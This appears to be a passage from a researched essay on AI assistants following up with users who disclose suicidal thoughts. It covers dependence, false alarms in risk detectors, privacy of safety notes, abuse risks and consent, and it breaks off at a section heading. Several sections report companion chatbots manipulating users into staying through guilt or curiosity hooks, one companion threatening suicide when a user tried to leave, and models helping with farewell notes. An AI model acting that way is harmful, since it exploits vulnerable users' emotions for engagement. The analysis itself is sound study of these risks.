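Suppose the light offer works. Ana talks to the assistant about her week, feels better, and comes back the next two nights. By spring she may have recovered and hardly use it, or she may be confiding in it instead of her sister.

A user is dependent on the assistant if relying on it crowds out other people or other help, or if they want to rely on it less and can't. Ana is dependent if the assistant has taken her sister's place. Talking to it every evening isn't dependence if she still sees her sister and is happy with the habit.

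People who worry about this often run three claims together:

1. Heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than other people.
2. Using a chatbot makes people lonelier.
3. Messages that a chatbot sends make people use it more, or make them lonelier.

There is good evidence that heavy chatbot users are lonelier, but the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier is mixed. Only the claim about messages directly concerns check-ins, and none of the trials described here tested that claim with messages sent while the user was away.

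### Lonely people and heavy use

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. It also cites studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness, though others suggest that companions can reduce it.

An association between loneliness and AI companion use could mean that using a companion makes people lonelier, or that lonely people seek one out. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users' chats, was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Loneliness and use may also each increase the other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, and continued use could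 then isolate them further from people offline.

The best-known study of heavy use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for earlier scores.

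Although the trial was randomised, this result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. A bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised less, but no group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. About six in ten of the 2,539 people recruited didn't finish.

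The study assigned conversation topics at random, and those results are more reassuring. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own topics, but they were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. The difference disappeared among people who talked for longer. The comparison may also be misleading because it adjusts for time spent chatting, which the topic assignment itself affected. The findings may not apply to conversations about suicide, which are very different from conversations about gratitude.

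OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also examined how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Software searched over 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and 4,076 users answered a survey. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of voice mode showed any given sign rarely or never, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use mostly stayed level or fell over time, though it rose for a minority. A company could therefore learn very little from an average across all users about whether check-ins are safe for the people most likely to become dependent.

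Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance on Claude, such as distress about message limits. In about a quarter, the user's other support had collapsed (it was absent, estranged or rejected). Most of the other users had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps. People may lean on Claude because they have little else, or Claude may have gradually replaced what they had. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's reliance grew or shrank.

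Dependence and loneliness don't always go together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. A company that tracked only loneliness would count these people as a success.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

To learn how chatbots affect people, researchers have to randomise whether people use one, or which kind they use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of this sort, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking".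 At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use earlier chats.

People who got the warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended than people who got the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also relied on the AI slightly more and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. The two groups' emotional and social health, including loneliness, did not measurably differ.

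Kirk and colleagues are most concerned about people who want the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they see as a possible early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants followed it. They estimate that one extra person develops the pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations are also about emotional matters, the estimate is one in 11. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which can suggest dependence but can't establish it.

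The results on memory are the most relevant to following up when a user returns. Participants noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. Yet memory had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health and few effects on anything else, though it did make them see the AI as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. So an assistant's memory of Ana seems less likely to make her dependent than a personality designed to win her affection, although the trial didn't test an assistant that brings up an earlier crisis.

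The topic of conversation made more difference. Compared with a month of talking about politics, a month of emotional conversations increased reliance by about 9 points and left people with marginally worse emotional health. But the people who had emotional conversations were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the conversations took up time that could have been better spent, rather than directly harming people.

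A month may be too short for loneliness to develop. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But how much people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The links were small, and because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being together, some participants may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to chatbots.

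Some experiments are more favourable to companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

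The experiment closest to a check-in lasted only a week. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), 314 people completed daily 15-minute chats with an AI companion, while a comparison group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt each day. The companion kept a short summary of what it had learned about each person. If someone went quiet for two minutes, it sent a message such as "Are you still there?" On average, loneliness fell from about 37 out of 100 before a chat to 31 afterwards. On four of the seven days, people who had just finished a chat were significantly less lonely than the comparison group.

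The relief may not have lasted. Loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, at least as fast as among the people who chatted. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people might have experienced the daily questions as caring. If so, being asked helped a little even without a conversation, though people may simply have given lower scores as they got used to the questions. The experiment didn't test the memory or the prompt separately, and the prompt came while the chat was still open, so the results can't show how a message would affect someone days after they closed the app.

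Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt better immediately after talking to a warm model, but that this effect weakened over the month. An assistant can give Ana some relief on a bad night without making her any less lonely in the long run.

### Messages that keep people from leaving

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's messages can increase use concerns replies to users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play users of six popular companion apps who said goodbye after four exchanges. It found emotional manipulation in 37% of 1,200 replies.

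Some replies used guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others used curiosity ("Before you go, there's something I want to tell you"). Five of the six apps sent replies like these. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so a companion app can evidently work without them. Because the users were simulated and the chats were short, we can't infer from the 37% how often real users get such replies.

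The researchers then tested similar replies in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured engagement only in the next few minutes would think these replies worked very well.

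Some companies go much further. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Some companions begged for love or claimed to need the user's care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The group was small and recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such messages are. But a message like that could be dangerous for a user who is suicidal and feels responsible for other people's distress.

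None of this shows that a check-in makes people dependent. A reply to a goodbye prolongs an existing conversation, whereas a check-in on Friday would start a new one. The effect could be weaker, because Ana can ignore a notification more easily than a plea, or stronger, because the check-in could revive a habit she was losing. A company could test this by randomly assigning consenting users to get a check-in or not. Months later, it could compare how much each group used the app, how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people.

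### When a check-in looks like marketing

Suppose Ana gets a notification on Friday saying, "Just checking in. How has your week been?" She can't tell from the message why the company sent it. It may be because she disclosed suicidal thoughts on Tuesday and agreed to a follow-up, or because she hasn't opened the app for three days and people who stay away that long often cancel.

Meta has worked on messages that could be confused with check-ins. In July 2025, Business Insider reported from leaked documents that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first, to bring them back and retain them. In one example, a chatbot about films sent a message saying it hoped the user was having a good day and asking about new favourite soundtracks. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages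 in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another.

In one way, these limits are stricter than a crisis line's. The 988 Lifeline's centres try at least three times to reach someone who has agreed to a follow-up call, so sending few messages doesn't by itself make outreach caring. The five-message rule is more revealing because it selects people who have already shown an interest in the chatbot, and would exclude Ana if she had typed two desperate sentences and closed the app.

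Four features of how a company runs its outreach are better evidence of its purpose than the wording:

| Feature | Safety check-in | Retention message |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | People who disclosed a serious danger and agreed to contact | People likely to come back, or likely to leave |
| What counts as success | The person is safer or has help, even without reopening the app | The person reopens the app or keeps paying |
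| What happens over time | Messages become less frequent and stop | Messages continue as long as they bring people back |
| Where it points | To a relative, friend, therapist or helpline | To the chat |

How the company measures success matters most, because it shapes who gets a check-in and how it's worded. User ratings aren't a safe measure. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models had their biggest advantage in the first conversation, so a short test would overestimate how much people value them. It would be better to measure whether people have talked to somebody since their check-in, although the company would have to ask them.

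It is easier for outsiders to check whether an assistant points users to other people. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations with suicidal users. They counted displacing human connection as harmful and encouraging it as protective. A similar test could cover the messages a company sends first. But a chatbot can encourage human contact and still become a substitute for it. Some of the people who relied heavily on Claude avoided other help even when Claude recommended it.

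Outsiders would need access to the company's records to check the other features. Some legislators have simply banned certain prompts that draw minors back to a chatbot, which the section after next covers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, allows for reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

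OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This rule appears in a section called "Respect real-world ties" and focuses on the user's other relationships, whereas Anthropic's test starts with what the user would want after thinking it over.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose Ana has stopped confiding in her sister, talks to the assistant every night, and says after careful thought that she prefers it this way. Her reliance seems to pass the test of reflection. But it has replaced confiding in her sister, so it counts as dependence as defined here, and the Model Spec would discourage the assistant from fostering it.

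It is also unclear when Ana should reflect. On Tuesday night, she might want the assistant to message her every day, or want nobody to contact her because she thinks she is a burden. A month later, she might be embarrassed by either answer. The assistant could act on a modest request on Tuesday and ask her again when she is feeling better. Coming to dislike the messages but finding it hard to do without them would be much stronger evidence of dependence than the number of messages she answers.

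Both documents mainly guide how a model behaves in a conversation. At most companies, the team that trains the model probably doesn't decide when the app sends notifications. So a model could follow either document perfectly while another team sends messages designed to bring users back.

### Care that continues and care that ends

Defenders of check-ins can reply that continued contact is often good care. A patient who sees the same GP for 15 years isn't usually called dependent, and nobody expects a therapist to stop after one session because the client might come to value the next. People in danger may need to rely on someone for a while, so the chance that Ana will come to like check-ins is a poor reason to withhold them.

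This reply is right about contact in general, but human services also plan how their contact will end. Therapists commonly discuss the end of treatment with a client well in advance. The 988 Lifeline tells people when its follow-up will stop. Motto's team sent its letters less often over time. Long relationships with GPs have no planned end, but the patient usually decides when to make an appointment. Similarly, Ana could keep using the assistant for as long as she liked, and only the check-ins it starts would need an end date.

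An abrupt ending can do harm. De Freitas and colleagues report that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Check-ins should be much easier to end than a romance, especially if Ana knows from the start how long they will last. In its last message, the assistant could say that it won't write again unless she asks, and remind her whom she planned to call on bad nights. If she discloses suicidal thoughts again, the assistant could offer a new set of check-ins.

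Stopping early is risky too. If the San Francisco letters did protect people, some may have needed frequent letters for longer. The risk of dependence is a reason to review check-ins after a few weeks, but it doesn't show that two weeks is better than six.

The hardest case is a user who has nobody else. When a human service stops contacting someone who still needs help, it can try to refer them to another service. If an assistant stops on the agreed date and no person has taken over, it avoids encouraging dependence but leaves the user without support. For that user, it would make more sense to continue the check-ins at longer intervals while helping them find a person or service to take over.

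## False alarms and who sees what is remembered

Ana said plainly that she was thinking of ending her life. To check in with people like her, software has to find them among everyone who uses the assistant, and it will sometimes pick the wrong people. For each person it picks, the company may then keep a note that they could be suicidal, and other people may read it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

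Take a million people who use an assistant in one week, and suppose that 0.15% of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. That makes 1,500 people at risk and 998,500 others. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people at risk. How far anyone can trust its flags then depends on how often it wrongly flags the others:

| | Wrongly flags 1% of the others | Wrongly flags 0.1% of the others |
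|---|---|---|
| People at risk it flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk it misses | 150 | 150 |
| Other people it flags | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

These error rates are assumptions. But because ordinary users outnumber people at risk by more than 600 to one, a detector that wrongly flags only one ordinary user in a hundred can still be wrong about seven in eight of the people it flags. Catching more of the people at risk hardly changes this. If the first detector caught all 1,500, the share of correct flags would rise only from 12% to 13%. For half its flags to be right, a detector that catches 90% of the people at risk could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary user in 740.

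More than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At that scale, the first detector would wrongly flag about ten million people a week and the second about a million.

OpenAI's real detector may do better than either. If OpenAI's 0.15% is simply the share of users its system flagged, the system wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of users. But OpenAI may have adjusted that figure. It also compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

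False alarms also build up over time. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and its errors are independent, someone who has 50 conversations has a nearly 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A company that never discarded old flags would collect notes on people who had never been in danger.

### What a wrong flag costs

If a flag leads only to a gentle question, a company could reasonably accept that only 12% of flags are correct. For each person who needs the question, about seven who don't would also get it, and most of those seven could say they're fine and carry on. But some people dislike such prompts enough to avoid them.

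False alarms are more serious when the message goes to a relative. If 12% of alerts were correct, seven families would get a frightening message about someone who wasn't in danger for each family that got a correct one. Even at 57%, there would be three false alerts for every four correct ones. A false alert can also reveal something true to Ana's sister, such as that Ana has been talking to a chatbot about her marriage, and that disclosure can't be undone.

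Sending the police could do even more harm. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, report that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

So a detector could be accurate enough to prompt a question but far too inaccurate to trigger an alert. A company should set a stricter threshold for alerts, even though it will then miss more people. Human review, which Trusted Contact uses before sending an alert, should also raise the share of alerts that are correct.

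### Detecting a disclosure and predicting an attempt

A flag may correctly identify someone who is expressing suicidal thoughts, or it may correctly predict that they will act on those thoughts, which is much harder to do.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of software designed to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The software flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Only 6% to 17% of the people it flagged went on to have the predicted outcome.

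They also calculated how often an alarm slightly better than the software they reviewed would be right. This alarm would go off ten times as often for people who later come to harm as for people who don't. If it were used to predict suicide over a year in the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be right. Among people a hospital had just treated for self-harm, 17% of its flags would be right for suicide and 66% for further self-harm. The alarm is equally good in all three cases, and the percentages differ only because the outcome is more common in some cases than in others.

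Spittal and colleagues conclude that such software is too inaccurate to use for deciding who gets help. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs instead. Chats contain different information from health records, so a detector that reads chats could be more or less accurate. But the evidence is a good reason for Ana's note to record what she said and when, without calling her "high risk". It is also a good reason to offer a check-in to everyone who makes a clear disclosure, rather than trying to rank them by danger.

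### How well current systems detect risk

Even clinicians don't fully agree on what a good response looks like. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, clinicians used a scoring guide called VERA-MH to rate how safely three chatbots behaved in 90 simulated conversations. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model used the same guide, its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

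The model was grading chatbots' replies, not finding people in danger, so this doesn't show that AI detects suicide risk as well as a clinician, although people sometimes read it that way. The clinicians' own ratings of the chatbots are more useful for Ana. They said a chatbot had failed to recognise a sign of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but had failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe in 53%. Asking directly is also the easiest way to correct a false alarm, because the user can say no.

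Detection gets much worse when people speak indirectly. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which someone wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. In another test, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that every model handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

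Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

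A company could make its detector more sensitive to veiled remarks, but it would then flag more novelists, philosophy students and grieving people. Most of these tests consist largely or entirely of conversations in which someone is in trouble, so they measure how much a system misses but provide little evidence about false flags, which matter most in the arithmetic above.

### A test on real conversations

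*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure false flags in real use. It examined Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a detector had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct.

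That looks far better than 12%, mainly because people bring these subjects to a mental health app more often. The detector wrongly flagged 0.84% of the other conversations, which is close to the first assumption in the table. If a detector with the same error rates screened a million people of whom 0.15% were at risk, only about 15% of its flags would be right. With only six cases, the detector's true catch rate could also plausibly be as low as 54%.

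Ash runs a separate safety classifier alongside its chatbot. In a wider search of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm, and one of those users had received crisis resources a week earlier. Having two systems look for the same danger helped, since the chatbot responded to most of the cases the classifier missed.

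One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the messages didn't trigger the classifier. No detector could be expected to decode them without the earlier explanation. This is a real argument for memory, because an assistant that had kept the explanation could have interpreted the colours.

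### Recognising distress without referring people to help

In October 2026, TIME reported on new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by the AI company Scale AI, measured this gap in detail. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply should include. The researchers then tested 25 models on these conversations.

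In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps clinicians wanted for getting the person help. The best model missed a step in 15.9% of such conversations and the worst in 69.6%.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It had offered nothing in the other 5.5%, which would be about 2%, rather than a third, of all the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis. Most of the failures were referrals that were too generic or left something out. In about a fifth of the longer failed conversations, the model had mentioned help earlier but dropped it from its last reply.

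Automatic filters can also react to the wrong thing. One model returned no reply in 34% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. These false alarms hurt agitated users by leaving them without a reply while they are distressed.

### Samaritans Radar

Two earlier attempts to detect suicide risk online show what can go wrong outside a test. In October 2014, Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter app. Anyone could sign up, and the app would scan the public tweets of everybody they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet with advice on offering support.

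Samaritans Radar scanned people's tweets without their consent and without notifying them. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were already public. Critics, including people with mental health problems, answered that posting something to followers is different from having software flag it as a sign of crisis and send it to one of them. A follower could be a bully or a stalker, and Radar's alerts would show them when their target was most vulnerable. Some people said they would stop tweeting about their mental health.

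Samaritans suspended the Radar app nine days after launch and closed it for good in March 2015. The UK's data protection regulator believed the app had risked causing distress and probably had not complied with the law.

Radar's biggest fault was letting the recipient of the alert choose whom to watch. Trusted Contact reverses this by letting Ana choose who may hear about her. A company that picked the recipient from her contacts would be much closer to repeating Samaritans' mistake.

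### Facebook's detection system

In March 2017, Facebook began testing software in the United States to detect suicidal posts. That November, it extended the system to most of the world except the European Union. The software scanned posts, live videos and friends' comments such as "Are you OK?" It passed worrying cases to human reviewers, who could show the user sources of help or contact the emergency services.

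Early versions of Facebook's software for detecting suicide risk had trouble with people who joked that their homework made them want to die. Engineers improved the software by also training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Friends' comments helped too, because people who know the writer can often tell a joke from a crisis, but an assistant in a private chat has no such comments.

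Facebook disclosed little about the results. In November 2017, it said the system had led to more than 100 welfare checks by emergency responders in a month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. Facebook didn't publish how many people the software had flagged, how many of those 3,500 had been in danger, or what happened to them afterwards. Without that information, outsiders couldn't calculate what share of the flags were right or tell whether the visits did more good than harm.

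At least one visit seems to have gone badly. The New York Times obtained police reports on several cases, including one in which a woman told an officer she wasn't planning to kill herself but still had to go to hospital for an assessment.

### Who could read the note

Radar judged each tweet by itself, but an assistant with a note about Tuesday would be checking someone already much more likely to be at risk. Suppose 40% of people who make a disclosure like Ana's are having suicidal thoughts again a few days later, roughly the share that Gould and colleagues found among crisis-line callers about two weeks after the call. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 86% of its flags would be correct.

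That is a large benefit, but it requires someone to store the note. Safety memories are new, so the documented cases below involve ordinary chats or therapy records, but the same readers could see a safety memory.

Staff and contractors are the people most likely to see what an assistant remembers about a user. In 2025, contract workers who rated conversations with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they often saw personal details such as names and phone numbers. People need some access to catch false alarms, so a company can't promise both careful review and complete privacy.

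Courts can order a company to hand over chats and to stop deleting them. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. The general duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although none of those users was a party to the case. Hanson warns that even when names are removed, language models may be able to re-identify people from distinctive details in what they wrote.

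Police can obtain chats with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known US warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data based on their prompts, in a child abuse investigation. A warrant in a case like that is hard to object to, but police could use the same legal process to obtain a note about Ana. Some countries still treat attempted suicide as a crime, and in those countries a record of an attempt could be used against the person it was meant to protect.

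Hackers have already used records of this kind to harm people. In 2020, a blackmailer who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from patients and published therapists' notes online. The theft affected about 33,000 people. In January 2025, security researchers found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet.

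Ana might worry most that someone who can pick up her phone will read her chats. After Sophie Rottenberg died, her best friend found Sophie's chats with an AI on her laptop. The discovery gave her family some answers, but a living person may have good reasons to keep such chats from the people around her.

### When a notification puts someone in danger

Suppose Ana had instead told the assistant on Tuesday that her partner hits her. On Friday, a message appears on her phone on the kitchen table, "You mentioned feeling unsafe at home. How are things now?" If her partner reads it, he learns that she has told someone. He might punish her, take the phone away, or search it for what else she has said.

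He wouldn't need any technical skill. In 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues reported on interviews and focus groups with 89 people in New York, both survivors of partner abuse and people who support them. Many abusers used ordinary features of phones and accounts. They knew the passcode, had forced their partner to reveal a password, or owned the account. The message might also appear on a shared tablet, a watch or a family email account that Ana had forgotten was connected.

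Even a message with harmless wording can be dangerous. Before the UK tested its emergency alert system in April 2023, the charity Refuge warned that the siren could reveal phones that people were hiding from abusive partners. The alert was the same for everybody and contained nothing private. The government published instructions for turning the alerts off.

Notifications usually travel through Apple's or Google's servers, so they also leave records with those companies. In December 2023, US senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments had been asking both companies for notification records.

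An assistant would have to ask Ana in advance whether anyone else might see its message and when she can safely talk, as crisis lines do before leaving a voicemail. If she isn't sure, it shouldn't send anything. This would leave some people who are both abused and suicidal without a message they would have welcomed, but the company can't tell who is holding the phone.

Following up when a user returns has the same problem, though less severely. Ana's partner may be the one who opens the app on Friday, and even the light offer to talk about "how things have been since Tuesday" would reveal that something happened on Tuesday. If Ana discloses abuse, the assistant could agree with her on an opening question, such as one about a recipe, and on the answer she will give. It would then raise the subject only after getting that answer. This would be safer, but a frightened person would have to remember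 a code.

### What each protection costs

An expiry date limits how long anyone can read the note, and it removes false flags without anyone having to find them. But if the note lasts two weeks and Ana comes back after three, the assistant can't follow up. The company also loses information that could help it recognise a later crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk. A court order can override the expiry date, so the company shouldn't guarantee deletion.

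Separate storage keeps the note away from the model that writes Ana's cover letter and from staff who have no reason to see it. But the model may then miss the significance of a remark that would be harmless from anyone else. The company would also have created a list of people who may be suicidal, which would be more useful to a blackmailer than the same notes scattered among millions of unrelated ones. And separate storage protects very little if the original conversation stays in Ana's chat history, where anyone holding her phone can read it.

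A notification reading "You have a reminder" reveals much less to someone who glances at the screen than one that mentions a bad night, but Ana may ignore it or take it for marketing. A note reading "Check in about Tuesday" is also discreet, but it doesn't give the model enough information to determine whether Tuesday was about suicidal thoughts, an abusive partner or an exam. The company could keep the note precise and encrypted, and make only the notification vague.

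Letting Ana read and correct the note is the best protection against false alarms, because she knows whether she was describing herself or a character in her novel. However, anyone who can unlock her phone could then read the note too. The company could require a separate password, but an abusive partner may demand that as well, and someone in distress may not manage another login. The company could also let her choose on Tuesday night to have no note at all. That may be the safest choice for someone whose partner checks her phone, even though the assistant will then have no record of Tuesday when she comes back.

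## What users can consent to and what the law allows

Ana could choose on Tuesday night to have no note, or to have one and get a message a couple of days later. Consent seems to settle the argument about follow-up, because people who want the assistant to check back and people who want it to wait can both accept a message she asked for.

If Ana agrees to outreach, that largely answers the objection that she should be in charge. But her agreement doesn't make the message useful or the company trustworthy. The company writes the question, and it could test wordings until nearly everyone said yes. "Is it all right if I check on you on Thursday?" is hard to refuse after an hour of kind replies from the assistant. Asking for consent also doesn't help people who refuse or who close the app before the assistant can ask. And Ana may give a different answer on Tuesday than she gave in the spring.

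### When to ask

In the spring, when she is well, Ana can read about what the company stores, think it over and talk to her sister before deciding. But she would be giving permission for a situation she may never have been in, and by Tuesday her answer could be months out of date. Few people will ever open the settings page, so if the company switches the feature on for everyone and treats leaving it on as consent, most of the people it counts as agreeing will never have seen the setting.

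A user in the middle of a crisis knows what a note about it would cover. But she may agree to the note to make the question go away, or refuse because she thinks she is a burden. Being suicidal doesn't by itself make someone unable to decide. Doctors usually test, for one decision at a time, whether a person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. Someone who can't make a sound decision about leaving hospital may still be able to decide whether she wants a follow-up message.

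Crisis lines ask for permission to follow up as the conversation ends, when the caller is often calmer but still remembers why a follow-up might help. This is harder for an assistant because people can usually tell when a phone call is ending, but Ana can close the app without warning. People who leave abruptly may include some of the most desperate. An assistant could ask as soon as it has talked through the immediate danger with her, though it would sometimes ask too early.

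When the company should ask for permission depends on what it wants to do. A single message is minor and Ana can cancel it, so asking on Tuesday seems fine. An alert to a third party can reveal something that can't be taken back, so the company should ask about that while she is well. It can then remind her of her choice on Tuesday, just as Trusted Contact warns users before their contact is notified.

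### Advance directives and changes of mind

People can already use a psychiatric advance directive to set out, while they are well, how doctors should treat them if a later crisis leaves them unable to decide for themselves. The directive might list the drugs they will and won't take, the hospital they prefer and the person to ring.

Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that they refuse help when they are manic, and may use an advance directive to ask doctors to treat them anyway. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas to be released. Some US states let people cancel a directive at any time, even during a crisis, and others only while they still have the capacity to decide.

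Suppose Ana wrote her assistant an instruction in the spring: "If I ever tell you I'm suicidal, message me two days later, even if I say I don't want you to." On Tuesday she tells it not to message her.

The case for following the spring instruction is that she expected this refusal. If she refuses because she feels like a burden, the refusal comes from the same state of mind that put her in danger. If she could cancel the instruction with one sentence, it would be useless on the nights she wrote it for.

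On the other hand, she may know something on Tuesday that she didn't know in the spring. Perhaps she now lives with someone who reads her phone. A hospital that relies on a directive has doctors who can examine the patient, and the patient usually has some way to challenge them, but the assistant has only what she types. If the company could decide that she lacked capacity whenever she said no, her consent would mean little, and other users who heard about it would have good reason never to agree to anything.

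I think her refusal on Tuesday should override her earlier consent to a message. The assistant can ask once why she changed her mind, because the answer might matter, but it should then cancel the message and make sure she has a helpline number. She loses one message of unproven benefit. An emergency already under way is a separate problem, because the case for calling an ambulance doesn't depend on her permission to send a message on Thursday.

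Alerts are harder, because a user can remove their trusted contact in the middle of a crisis. A company could offer a small Ulysses contract, which would let people choose, while well, to have any removal take effect a day later. But someone whose contact had since become abusive would need to remove them at once, so the delay shouldn't be the default, and it may be too dangerous to offer at all.

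### People whom consent leaves out

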